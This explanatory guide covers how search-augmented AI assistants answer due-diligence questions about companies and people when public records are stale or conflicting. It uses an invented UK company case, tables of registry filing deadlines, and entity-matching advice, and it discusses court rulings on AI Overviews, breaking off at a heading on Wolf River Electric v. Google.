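# How AI assistants should handle due-diligence questions when public records conflict or are stale

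## What a due-diligence question asks, and how an assistant answers it

Due diligence means checking a company, a person or an asset before relying on it, for instance before paying, hiring, lending or investing. Merriam-Webster's *due diligence* entry gives the professional sense, an investigation that an accounting or law firm usually carries out for someone considering a deal. The *Due diligence* page on ACT Wiki, a reference site for corporate treasurers, gives a looser, everyday sense, the reasonable investigation that a business or person would undertake before entering a contract. Someone who looks up a supplier before sending it money is doing due diligence in this sense, and may well do it by asking an AI assistant. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which requests for information grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in a year.

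Due-diligence questions mostly concern organisations, people or finances. Users ask whether a company exists, who owns it, and whether it holds the licence it claims. They ask whether a person is a director and whether the person's name appears on a sanctions list. They also ask what a business earns and whether it can pay its debts. Users rarely separate these questions. For example, a buyer about to pay a supplier wants to know whether the goods will arrive, which can depend on all of them.

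Many of the answers are in registers, the official lists that public bodies keep, such as a company register, a sanctions list or a regulator's list of licensed firms. A company register largely records what companies have reported, and they report things after they happen. A user who asks "Is it solvent?" wants to know whether the company is solvent on the day they send the money, and the register may not be up to date by then.

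### From question to answer

A language model on its own answers from its training data, the text it learned from. A search-augmented assistant also uses documents it looks up. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model decides whether to search, and the software runs the search and returns the results. This can happen several times before the model writes an answer and cites its sources. According to the guide, Claude searches when a request concerns organisations or people whose circumstances might have changed, so a due-diligence question ought to trigger a search, though developers can make the model search more or less readily. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, and research on several entities can take ten or more.

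A search returns a list of pages, each with a title and often a short extract, or snippet. The model can open a page and read it, or answer from the snippets. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) give an example of a model answering from snippets and getting it wrong. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March, but the model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed that Chriss held the post, citing PayPal's own website.

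With search, Luna gave the current answer to 93.5% of plain questions, but it opened no page in more than half of its searches. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of other models identical, frozen search results. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This gap might exist only because models skip reading pages on certain kinds of question, but a further test makes that less likely to be the full explanation. On about 50 sports claims, one model endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the researchers supplied that page. A second model's errors fell from 11 to one. A third, smaller model's errors fell only from 16 to 8, so supplying the right page does not always prevent errors.

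Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that search snippets often leave out the context a reader needs. A search for when Toyota "first came" returned snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seem to conflict. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history.

The process can also fail in other places, which Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) separate by stage in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. The model may write a bad query, for example one that names the wrong year. The query may be fine, but the search may miss the page that holds the answer because older pages outrank it. Or the search may return the right page and the model may still answer wrongly. To isolate this last case, Hu and colleagues reran failed questions with only the pages that held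 the answer, and if the model then succeeded, they ran it again with the other pages mixed back in. They looked most closely at GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest of the 13 models they tested. For both, the main weakness came after retrieval, when the models had the evidence they needed but were misled by conflicting material. Newer models have since replaced these two, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current assistants, though the stages are still the same.

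### Two sources of old information

Such an assistant can be out of date for two separate reasons, and a search cures only one of them.

One source is the training data, which stops at a cutoff date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for the current Claude models. Outdated facts in the training data do more harm than gaps in what the model knows about later events. A model that learned who ran PayPal in 2025, for example, has no way to tell from that fact alone when it stops being true. For a small private company, the training data may contain almost nothing, so the risk is almost entirely in the pages the assistant reads.

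The pages an assistant reads can be old in two ways. A page may contain a stale record, one that was true when it was made but no longer is. Such records stay online beside newer ones, as Hu and colleagues point out, and nobody is obliged to remove them. The assistant may also be reading an old copy of the page, because the services behind assistants store fetched pages and reuse them for later questions, including other users' questions. Chen and colleagues tested this with public web addresses that return a constantly rising number, such as the length of a blockchain. They asked four companies' services for the current value every 45 minutes for about three days. Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's were typically about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

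A delay of a few hours will seldom matter for due diligence, because a company register may itself be weeks behind events, but a longer delay can. When Chen and colleagues asked about 90 homepages that change often, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than a week old, which is long enough to miss an insolvency notice. The user cannot tell that the copy is old, because the answer does not show its age.

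### Three dates

It helps to attach three dates to any record. The event date is when something happened. The filing date is when somebody reported it to the register. The retrieval date is when the assistant read the record or, if it read a stored copy, the date of that copy. Suppose a director resigns on 3 March and the company reports this on 15 March. An assistant that reads the register on 10 March will still find the director listed, even though the register is properly kept. This delay between an event and its appearance in a register is called the registry lag, and it depends partly on filing deadlines. For a newspaper article or an official notice, the publication date replaces the filing date.

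Assistants' tools differ in which of these dates they supply. Anthropic's page-fetching tool reports when it retrieved each page, while the other three services that Chen and colleagues tested returned no retrieval time. Anthropic's search results also include the date the site was last updated. That date applies to the page rather than the record, so a two-year-old balance sheet will look one day old if a data site rebuilt its page last night. The assistant has to take the event date and the filing date from the record itself.

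### The worked case: Harrow Vale Components Ltd

Harrow Vale Components Ltd is an invented company, and its director Anna Reid is an invented person. The company is a UK private company, registered in England for the purposes of the example. On 6 December 2026 a user who is about to pay it a £40,000 deposit asks an assistant whether it is solvent and whether Anna Reid is still a director. The assistant searches and finds four things:

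- (a) The company register gives the company's status as "active", lists Reid as a director, and holds accounts for the year to 31 March 2025, which show net assets of £1.2 million.
- (b) A trade-press article of 20 November 2026 says that Reid left on 30 October.
- (c) An official gazette notice of 2 December 2026 reports a winding-up petition against the company.
- (d) Three data sites repeat what the register says.

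Reid's departure, the article and the notice all came after the training cutoffs that OpenAI and Anthropic give for the models above, so an assistant answering from memory would have no information about them.

According to Quality Company Formations, an agency that helps people set up companies, "active" status means only that the company legally exists and has not been dissolved. It does not show whether the company trades. Companies House (2024), which keeps the UK register, counts dormant companies on it alongside trading ones. The accounts describe the company as it stood twenty months before the user's question, and the next set is not yet due.

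A winding-up petition asks a court to close a company and have its assets sold to pay its creditors. A creditor can bring one over a debt of £750 or more (Steven, *How does the winding up petition process work?*), and the court then either dismisses it or makes a winding-up order. A petition therefore doesn't prove that the company is insolvent, and the company may genuinely dispute the debt. But a petition is still serious, because banks usually freeze the company's account once they see the notice. If the court makes the order, ordinary creditors share whatever remains after secured creditors and costs, and a customer who had paid a deposit and received nothing would normally be among them.

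*The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016* requires notice of a creditor's petition to appear at least seven business days after the company receives the petition and at least seven business days before the hearing. With a notice on 2 December, the company must have had the petition by 23 November, and the hearing cannot come before 11 December unless the court directs otherwise. The court has therefore very probably decided nothing by the day of the user's question, so the register can still list the company as "active". Under section 130 of the Insolvency Act 1986, *Consequences of winding-up order*, a copy of the order must go to the registrar of companies, and so far there is no order to send. The register and the notice are consistent because they cover different stages of the same process, which is presumably why the Insolvency Service's *Search for people or companies in insolvency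 proceedings* points the public to both.

The records on Reid seem to conflict. The register is the official source, but it might be out of date. The article is more recent but not official, and "left" could mean that Reid gave up a job and kept a seat on the board. The data sites match the register, but they are copies, which repeat a claim from another source and add no evidence of their own. Companies House makes copying easy by letting anyone's software draw on its data free of charge.

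### The poor answer

Suppose the assistant replies: "Harrow Vale Components Ltd is an active, financially healthy company with net assets of £1.2 million. It is run by Anna Reid."

The answer reads well, and most of it goes back to an official source. The user might send the money because of it. In Bloomberg Government's *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026), lawyers writing about AI in company acquisitions warn against "mistaking fluency for accuracy", which applies here. Few users would catch the problem by following links, even if the answer had any. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries only 1% of the time. The search had returned all four findings, so in Hu and colleagues' terms this is a failure after retrieval.

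The assistant made several mistakes, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented the others. On solvency, it treated "active" as a judgement on the company's health, when it is a legal status. It presented a figure from March 2025 as current. It also used net assets as a measure of solvency, though a company can own £1.2 million more than it owes, mostly in machinery and unsold stock, and have no cash for this month's bills. And it left out the petition, which was the newest record it had and the most relevant to the question.

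The assistant repeated the register's entry for Reid and left out the article, so the user never learns that there is any doubt. If it counted sources, it would have found four pages that have Reid still in the post and one that disagrees, without noticing that three of the four are copies of the first. No record supports "run by" either, because a list of directors does not show who is in charge.

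The reply also omits the company's registration number, so the user cannot check that this is the Harrow Vale they are about to pay and not another firm with a similar name. It does not link its statements to sources or give dates, which hides that its newest information is a balance sheet from the spring of the previous year. It sounds equally certain throughout, even though the register confirms that the company exists but none of the four findings shows that it can pay its debts.

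## Which records to consult, and how far behind they run

In the worked case, even a careful reply based on the company register alone would have failed the buyer, because the register holds nothing about this month's cash. Before relying on any record, an assistant needs to know who supplies the data, whether anyone checks it, how long the supplier has to update it, and what the record leaves out even when everyone follows the rules.

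The table lists the main deadlines. Most of those in the EU column are maximums, and each country makes its own law within them. American companies register with a state, so practice varies within the US too. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whether directly or through other companies.

| Record | Who supplies it, who checks it | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
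| Changes of director | The company; the UK registrar also verifies directors' identities | 14 days | Varies by state, often a yearly or two-yearly report | Varies by country |
| Private-company accounts | The company; auditors check the larger ones | 9 months after year end | No general duty to publish | At most 12 months after year end |
| Listed-company reports | The company; auditors check the annual accounts | 4 months (annual), 3 months (half-yearly) | 60–90 days (annual), 40–45 days (quarterly), 4 business days (major events) | 4 months (annual), 3 months (half-yearly) |
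| Beneficial owners | The company or the owner; checks vary | 14 days after the company learns of a change; open to the public | 30 days, foreign companies only; closed to the public | Varies by country, 28 days from July 2027; limited access |
| Sanctions lists | The government decides and publishes | On listing | On listing | On publication in the EU's Official Journal |
| Insolvency notices | Courts, creditors and liquidators | Petition: 7 business days before the hearing; voluntary liquidation: 14 days after the resolution | Court docket, usually on the day of filing | As soon as possible after proceedings open |
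| Charity returns | The charity; auditors or examiners check larger charities' accounts | 10 months after year end (England and Wales) | 4½ months, plus 6 on request | No common rule |
| Professional discipline | The regulator decides and publishes | Solicitors: normally after the time for a review has passed | Varies by state and profession | Varies by country |

### Company registers

In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 gives a company 14 days to report that a director has joined or left, and once a year the company must confirm that its details are up to date.

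For most of its history, Companies House accepted these filings without checking them. In *Getting Companies House in order*, an April 2023 article for the consumer magazine Which?, Lipson described a service that registered new companies without investigation as long as the forms were complete. The website carried a small disclaimer that nobody had verified the information. Still, of more than 1,400 Which? members who answered a survey, 29% wrongly believed that Companies House checked directors' identity documents.

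The law has since changed, and Companies House staff can now query or reject a filing. Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) lists among the registrar's legal objectives that the register should be accurate and should not give the public a misleading impression. In the year to March 2026, staff acted against 157,679 companies, about 3% of the 5.48 million on the register. Their actions ranged from removing information to striking a company off. This enforcement figure is a poor guide to how many entries are wrong, because it leaves out false entries that nobody noticed.

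An official accuracy rate would be more useful, and something close to one may eventually exist. The National Audit Office audits UK public bodies, and its *Reforms to Companies House* describes a study, still in progress, of whether the new powers are making the register more reliable. Until then, the best clues come from work done for other purposes. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that identity checks on more than 12 million appointments led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data, a rate of roughly 0.6%. The checks compare details such as a date of birth with the register, so the figure doesn't show whether the accounts or shareholdings are right.

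The registry itself also causes some delay. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* notes that its online services were unavailable from 12 to 16 June 2026, which slowed the removal of companies. A company due to come off the register that week may have stayed listed as "active" for longer.

American state registers usually contain less. Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, does not require limited liability companies to name their owners or managers or to file accounts. An assistant that finds no official figures for such a company therefore can't infer anything about its finances.

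### What UK identity verification proves

Identity verification became compulsory for UK company directors on 18 November 2025. Directors prove who they are through a government login service or an authorised agent, receive a personal code, and give that code for each post they hold. A new director must verify before taking up the post. Existing directors had to verify with the first annual confirmation statement that fell due in the twelve months after the requirement began.

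The requirement also covers "people with significant control", the UK register's term for beneficial owners. They have separate 14-day windows. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), the window for an owner who is also a director follows the company's confirmation date, while for other existing owners it falls at the start of their birth month. Someone who is both an owner and a director must give the code twice.

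Companies House describes the check as "designed solely to prove that people are who they say they are". It would catch a stolen or invented identity, which was a real problem on the register. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) points out that the directors listed there have included Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. But a verified person can still file false accounts or act as a front for somebody else. A "Verified" label on Anna Reid's entry would mean that a real Anna Reid had given her code for the post, but she could still have left the post by 6 December.

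Large parts of the register also remain outside the scheme. In January 2026, Companies House staff confirmed that companies that own other companies had no verification requirement. Spotlight on Corruption, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, said in June that the government had set no timetable for limited partnerships or for companies that act as directors of other companies. If a parent company owned Harrow Vale, the assistant would have to repeat the checks on the parent. If the parent were overseas, the assistant would have to search outside the UK register.

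Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that by 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement. Another 11.4%, or more than 600,000 of the about 5.5 million companies on the register, were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. The figure of 12.18 million counts verified appointments rather than people, and one person can hold several posts.

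The 88.1% may also overstate compliance among owners, because some owners' deadlines are not tied to the confirmation statement. In May 2026, 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default, according to figures that Spotlight on Corruption obtained through a freedom of information request. *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that Companies House still saw owners as a particular problem in August, partly because some directors did not realise they had to give their code a second time. A missing verification is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

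Directors can still act for months without verifying their identities. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes the first convictions the agency obtained for this, in September 2026. One director had signed company accounts while unverified and completed the check about nine months after the deadline. The court fined her £166. It fined another director £80 for signing accounts and delivering them to the register while unverified.

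An assistant can at least read the verification status on the register, which either labels each role "Verified" or gives the date by which verification is due. If that date has passed, verification is overdue. Salvador reports that Companies House plans to add explicit notes to overdue entries but has not given a start date. Until it adds them, an entry without a note may still be overdue.

### How old the newest accounts can be

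Filing deadlines make accounts look fresher than they are. A UK private company has nine months from the end of its financial year to file, so accounts that arrive on the last permitted day are already nine months old. They then remain the newest accounts until the next set replaces them, which can take another year. The greatest lawful age is therefore the length of the reporting period plus the filing deadline:

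12 months + 9 months = 21 months.

Harrow Vale's accounts, at 20 months old, are close to that limit. The accounts for the year to 31 March 2026 are due by 31 December, so nothing is overdue, and an assistant would be wrong to treat the age of the figures as a warning sign. Waiting 25 days for the next set would be of limited help, because those accounts will describe the company as it was eight months before the notice of the winding-up petition.

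A company's newest accounts are usually no more than 21 months old, but they could reach 27 months if the company extends its financial year to 18 months, which the law allows within limits. A new company normally has 21 months from incorporation before its first accounts are due, so a blank accounts page is normal for a young company but suspicious for an old one.

The accounts may also leave out what the user asked about. Small UK companies can omit the profit and loss account from the copy they file, so a user who asks what such a business earns may find a balance sheet but no figure for sales or profit. Many of these companies also do not need an auditor. *The latest Companies House updates*, from the accountancy body ACCA, reports that in June 2026 the government announced how it would carry out reforms to what companies file, partly to make the data more reliable. The reforms will not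 add detail to accounts already on the register.

In the EU, Directive 2013/34 lets member states give limited companies up to 12 months to publish their accounts, so a company's newest accounts can be 24 months old. Most private companies in the US publish no accounts.

The deadline for reporting a director's departure is much shorter than the one for filing accounts. If Reid stopped being a director on 30 October, the company should have reported it by 13 November, and by 6 December the report would be 23 days late. Lawful delay can explain the old accounts but not the register entry for Reid, so either she is still a director or the company has missed a deadline.

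### Listed companies

Publicly traded companies must report faster. In the US, they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Annual reports are due 60 to 90 days after year end, depending on the company's size and type, and quarterly reports are due 40 or 45 days after quarter end. For the largest companies, the newest figures are oldest just before the annual report is due, when the third-quarter figures are about five months old (three months plus 60 days).

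In September 2025, SEC chair Paul Atkins said the commission would propose letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. On that schedule, a large company's latest figures could be about eight months old (six months plus 60 days). An assistant should check which schedule applies before drawing conclusions from a missing quarterly report.

US-listed companies must also report certain events within four business days, including a bankruptcy filing or a director's departure. If Harrow Vale had been US-listed, it would have had to disclose Reid's 30 October exit from the board by 5 November. UK and EU listed companies publish half-yearly figures and must separately disclose, as soon as possible, information likely to move the share price.

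Auditors check the annual figures but usually give quarterly ones a lighter review. The filings also mostly cover the group as a whole, so a user about to sign a contract with a subsidiary may find excellent group accounts but almost nothing about the subsidiary itself, which is the company that will owe them the money.

### Who owns the company

The UK publishes beneficial owners on the company register for free. The main test is whether someone holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, though the power to appoint or remove directors can also count. A company with four unconnected shareholders who hold exactly 25% each may have nobody to report, in which case it must tell the register so. Spouses or business partners who hold small stakes separately may not appear either. The entries that do appear can contradict one another, which is part of the problem of matching records to the right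 company.

In the US, by contrast, most companies no longer have to report their owners. The Corporate Transparency Act would have made millions of American companies report them to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, but in March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the US. Now only foreign companies registered to do business there have to file, normally within 30 days. The public never had access to the database, so the change makes little practical difference to an ordinary user. But an assistant that relies on one of the many 2024 guides describing the old duty could wrongly conclude that an American supplier has broken the law by not filing.

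EU countries keep ownership registers, but not all of them are open to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down, on privacy grounds, the rule that gave the general public access. Directive 2024/1640 replaced it with access for people who can show a legitimate interest, and member states had until 10 July 2026 to put those provisions into law. Journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering qualify. Someone about to do business with a company may also qualify if they want to rule out a link to money laundering, which could include a buyer paying a deposit. That person has to apply, and an assistant searching the open web cannot do it for them, but it can tell them that the register exists and how to request access.

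### Sanctions and insolvency

A sanctions list has almost no registry lag, because it records the government's own decisions to list people. Delays come from relying on outdated copies. The UK used to publish two lists but closed one on 28 January 2026, leaving the UK Sanctions List as the only official source. An assistant that reads a saved copy of the closed list will miss everyone added since then.

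The lists also omit some companies that sanctions cover. Under US rules, a company is blocked if sanctioned people together own 50% or more of it, even if it isn't listed. UK asset freezes extend to companies that a sanctioned person controls or owns more than half of. Searching for a company's name is therefore not enough, and checking its owners depends on ownership data with the gaps described above. Each government also keeps its own list, so a company can be on the American list but not the British one.

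Insolvency notices are the records most relevant to the question Harrow Vale's customer asked, but they too are published after the event. Harrow Vale had received the petition at least nine days before the public notice. When shareholders decide to close a company themselves, they have 14 days to publish the resolution. An assistant that checked during either interval would find no notice, even though the company was already in serious trouble.

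Earlier signs of financial difficulty are harder to find. England and Wales have a register of court judgments for unpaid debts, but it charges for searches, and a debtor who pays within a month can have the entry removed. The US federal courts' records system requires an account and charges for most documents. A free web search doesn't properly cover either source. If a supplier has waited six months for payment without going to court, no official record will show the debt.

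### Charities

Charities in England and Wales have ten months from year end to send their annual return to the Charity Commission, so the newest figures can be 22 months old. Many charities are also companies and file accounts at Companies House within nine months, so an assistant may find newer accounts there than on the charity register.

Most US charities must file a tax return, Form 990, within four and a half months of the end of their financial year, and they can extend that deadline by six months. Churches do not have to file one, so finding no return for a church is unsurprising, but finding none for a large medical charity would deserve a second look.

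### Professional regulators and the Blind Justice test

Regulators' lists differ from company registers because the regulator writes the entries and has usually investigated what it publishes about misconduct. Lipson recommends the UK financial regulator's register as a more reliable guide to financial firms than Companies House, since it shows which services each firm may provide and warns about known scams.

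In September 2026 the charity Blind Justice UK published a test that suggests AI assistants often don't consult the relevant records. *UK justice charity warns against taking AI’s advice on law firms* (So, 2026) describes what happened when the charity's founder, Edward Romain, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about solicitors. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors in England and Wales.

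Romain first asked for the top conveyancing solicitors (who handle property sales) in Doncaster. All three chatbots put the same firm first, and the SRA had penalised it. For Maidenhead, Claude suggested a firm that the SRA had shut down seven months earlier. Romain then asked whether a particular Norwich firm was a good choice, and none of the chatbots mentioned that it had been fined for failing to replace client money.

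The chatbots had drawn on Google listings and review sites. They mostly mentioned the SRA through the "SRA-regulated" badge that review sites display as a mark of quality. The badge shows that the SRA regulates a firm, which is also true of firms with long disciplinary records. When Romain asked specifically for disciplinary information, the chatbots produced it. This suggests that they could find at least some of the decisions but had not searched for them, so better reasoning over the review pages would not have fixed the problem.

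The test that So reports covered only three questions and three chatbots, which is enough to show that the failure happens but far too little to show how often. Romain may also have picked towns where a prominent firm had a record. Blind Justice has an interest in the result, too, since it campaigns for the SRA to publish more. The Law Gazette has reported Blind Justice's complaint that thousands of cases closed at an early stage disappear from view, including any repeated complaints about the same firm. The Maidenhead answer is still serious, because a person selling a house could have lost days trying to instruct a firm that no longer existed.

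Blind Justice recommends that AI developers train chatbots to check the SRA's register and say whether a firm has been penalised or closed. It also recommends that the SRA publish its sanctions as open data that software can read, and stop removing decisions after three years.

The three-year rule is partly out of date. The SRA's *Publishing regulatory and disciplinary decisions* explains that since June 2025 the publication period has depended on the sanction. A rebuke stays up for three years and a forced closure for five. Most fines on firms stay up for five or ten years, depending on severity, but fixed penalties for lesser breaches come down after three. The SRA did not apply the new periods to earlier decisions, most of which keep the three-year limit. Its consumer page, *Our approach to publication*, still says that most decisions come down after three years.

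The SRA also generally waits until the time for requesting a review has passed before it publishes a sanction. It makes an exception for closures, since clients need to know about them at once. An assistant that searches the SRA's decisions in December 2026 will therefore miss some very recent sanctions and most of those from before December 2023. A firm fined in autumn 2023 may look the same there as one the SRA has never fined.

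## Matching records to the right company or person

An assistant can search the right register and still open the wrong entry, because names are not unique. Many apparent conflicts come from two accurate records about different subjects. Suppose the search in the worked case had also returned, alongside the entry marked "active", a 2019 notice that Harrow Vale Components Ltd had been dissolved. The notice could be about an earlier company with the same name. UK law only stops a new company from taking a name already on the register, so once a company dissolves or renames itself, another can use the old name.

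In the US, each state checks new company names against its own list, so unrelated companies in Delaware and Ohio can have the same name. Parents and subsidiaries also often have similar names, which journalists shorten. An article about "Harrow Vale" might concern the company the buyer is paying, its parent or a sister company.

An assistant has to confirm that two records describe the same company or person before it decides which is newer or more reliable. Otherwise, it may treat records about different companies or people as conflicting and wrongly reject one.

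### Companies

It is safest to match companies by company number. Companies House gives each company an eight-character number, which stays the same when the company changes its name or address. The assistant should note the jurisdiction along with the number, because companies in different countries can have the same number. Gazette notices normally include the number, so in the worked case the assistant can compare the number on the winding-up petition notice with the one on the register. If the numbers differ, the petition concerns a different company.

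The legal entity identifier, or LEI, is a 20-character code that identifies a company across borders. A free public database links it to the company's legal name, its home register, its number there and sometimes its parent. Firms that trade in financial markets generally need an LEI, but most small companies have never applied for one, so the buyer could conclude nothing about Harrow Vale from the lack of one. Holders are supposed to renew the code every year. If an LEI has lapsed, nobody has recently confirmed the details, but the company may be trading normally.

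The assistant should search under every name the company has used. The UK register lists former names with the date each one ended. For each name, the assistant should accept only results from the period when the company used it. Otherwise, it may attribute to the company the debts of someone else who had the name before or afterwards.

News articles and reviews rarely include a company registration number, so the assistant has to match them to the register using details that few other companies would share, such as a director, a website or an unusual product. A shared registered address is weak evidence, because some formation agents register thousands of companies at one address. A clear contradiction should outweigh several similarities. For example, a company formed in 2022 did not lose a lawsuit in 2018, even if the name and town match.

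Even a perfect match only shows which company's records to read. A fraudster can print a genuine company's number on a false invoice, so the buyer still needs to check that the bank account belongs to Harrow Vale.

### People

People have no public equivalent of the company number. The UK register shows each director's month and year of birth (but not the day), nationality, country of residence and other appointments. If a news article gives an age that doesn't fit Anna Reid's month and year of birth, it is about another Anna Reid.

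How much a birth month proves depends on how common the name is. Suppose 40 directors share a name and their births are spread evenly over 50 years, or 600 months. The chance that at least one of the other 39 shares a given director's birth month is:

1 − (599/600)³⁹ ≈ 6%.

With 1,000 directors of the same name, the chance rises to about 81%. A matching birth month is therefore good evidence that two records refer to the same person when the name is rare, but poor evidence when it is very common.

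Linked appointments can provide the missing evidence. If the article mentions that Reid is also a director of an engineering firm, and the register lists that firm among her appointments, the match is strong. But the links are incomplete. Someone who has filed under slightly different details may have two separate entries, and an assistant that reads only one could miss several failed companies listed under the other.

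AI systems can also confuse people with different names who appear on the same page. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a newspaper illustrator whose name appeared in a story about a historical child murder. Google's AI summaries named the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges in his complaint that Google's AI described him as serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The television series about Keene features another man who is serving life, so a mix-up between them is plausible, though no court has found that it happened.

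### When to ask the user

An assistant should ask which subject the user means when more than one candidate remains, the choice would change the answer, and the user can probably settle it. In the worked case, the buyer can settle it by giving the registered number on Harrow Vale's order form, since UK companies must show this number on their order forms and websites. Asking for the number is better than asking "Which Harrow Vale do you mean?", because the buyer may not know that there are several.

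If the conversation already shows which company the user means, for instance because only one candidate is in the town the user mentioned, the assistant should go ahead and state the name and number of the company it checked, so the user can spot a mistake. If the user can't help, the assistant should report on each candidate separately, because merging them would mix one firm's accounts with another's winding-up petition. A match to a criminal record or sanctions list needs stronger evidence than a match to an address, because a wrong accusation does more harm.

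### Finding the parent company

Checking who owns a supplier means linking legally separate companies whose names may show no connection. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) tested how well names reveal these links, using a benchmark called CORPFAM drawn from 6.6 million US federal contract records for the 2025 financial year. Government suppliers must report their ultimate parent when they register, so Gupta could check the results against those reports. The benchmark contains 13,716 true parent links across 10,307 corporate families, plus three false links for each true one, for a total of 54,864 pairs.

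Gupta sorted the true links by how much the names had in common. In 55% of them, the names were identical apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. In another 21.5%, the names shared at least one distinctive word, not counting terms such as "Inc" and "Holdings". In the remaining 23.5%, they shared none, as with Heico and Blue Aerospace, which Heico owns.

The best of four methods that compared spelling found 100% of the links between identical names, 49.9% of those between different names that shared a distinctive word, and 4.2% of those between names that shared none. A fifth method, which used a small language model to compare the names' meanings, found 64.3% of the second group but only 4.7% of the third.

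Most links between organisations whose names share no distinctive word are lost before matching begins, so better matching would not solve the problem. Comparing every pair among 114,230 organisations would take about 6.5 billion comparisons, so systems first draw up a shortlist of pairs. Gupta tried seven ways of shortlisting, including by address and by sound, but together they picked up only 6.8% of these links. Addresses helped little because only 5.9% of the parent companies had received a contract themselves, and the rest, often holding companies, had no address in the data.

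Most links between such different names are real, not errors in the data. Gupta checked 794 of them against the lists of subsidiaries that US-listed companies file with the SEC, and confirmed 64.2%. When Gupta repeated the check using randomly chosen parents' filings, the rate fell to 0.16%. The share of real links is probably higher than 64.2%, since companies can leave minor subsidiaries off their lists.

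Gupta tested fairly simple matchers and did not examine whether a large language model already knows who owns whom, so the 4.2% does not estimate how often an AI assistant would find the parent. A search-augmented assistant can also look up the parent in a filing, which is close to the remedy Gupta proposes. The results show that it needs to do this, because an assistant that searches only for pages with a similar name will miss many parents, along with any sanctions that reach the supplier through its owner.

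### When a registry disagrees with itself

Official ownership data can also be wrong. The US government publishes the same supplier registrations through two channels, a lookup service for individual suppliers and a bulk archive of contracts. Gupta found 248 suppliers for which both channels listed a parent company other than the supplier itself. The parent identifiers matched exactly for 64.9% of them. Many of the differences were minor, but for 46 suppliers (18.5%) the channels listed substantively different parents. Another 264 suppliers had a parent in one channel and none in the other.

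Gupta identified three causes. Some suppliers had changed owner between the dates of the two snapshots. For others, an acquisition was complete but the registration had not yet been updated. The rest were errors. Errors in the archive as a whole include a removals company listed as the parent of 103 waste-management businesses.

The 18.5% figure is rough because the sample is small and, as Gupta notes, the download from the lookup service was interrupted and does not represent all suppliers. It also covers only US government contractors. Still, an assistant that finds two official parents for one supplier should compare the identifiers before assuming that it has matched the wrong company. If they show that both records describe the same supplier, the records do disagree about its parent, and their dates may explain why.

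### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The chatbots in Blind Justice's test left out real penalties against law firms. A bad match can cause the opposite error by attributing one company's misconduct to another. LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May 2026 (case number 26 O 869/26), concerns a mistake of this kind in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results.

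The claimants were a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the publisher's online shop plus the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and described the business as known for disreputable practices. It then listed features of the alleged scam and gave advice on what to do about it. A search six days later produced a similar text. The first source in the overviews was a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning did not mention the publishers, and none of the other linked pages connected them with that company.

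The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. They filled in the online form Google directed them to, but a search on 10 February still returned much the same claims. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that appeared in similar contexts. Google's system could evidently distinguish the two by then, but the damage had already begun.

Google argued that it was only presenting other people's content, and that readers could see and check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that readers might be able to check, but held that this does not normally free anyone from liability for a false statement. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without turning to the article. It found that readers had no reason to look further, because the overview was complete in itself and gave no sign that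 it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The false connection was not on the linked pages, so the court treated it as Google's own statement.

The court ordered Google to stop making most of the contested claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It rejected part of the application, including a request to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt-collection business. The publishers had not shown that this claim was false, and the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it true.

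The ruling was interim, so it required less proof than a full trial. The court relied on a sworn statement that the publishers had no connection to the other companies, and Google offered no specific evidence against it. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal, so a higher court may take a different view. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, a Frankfurt court had already accepted in September 2025 that Google could in principle be liable for false overviews. That court rejected the surgeons' claim because it found that the overview, read in full, was not false.

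### Wolf River Electric v. Google

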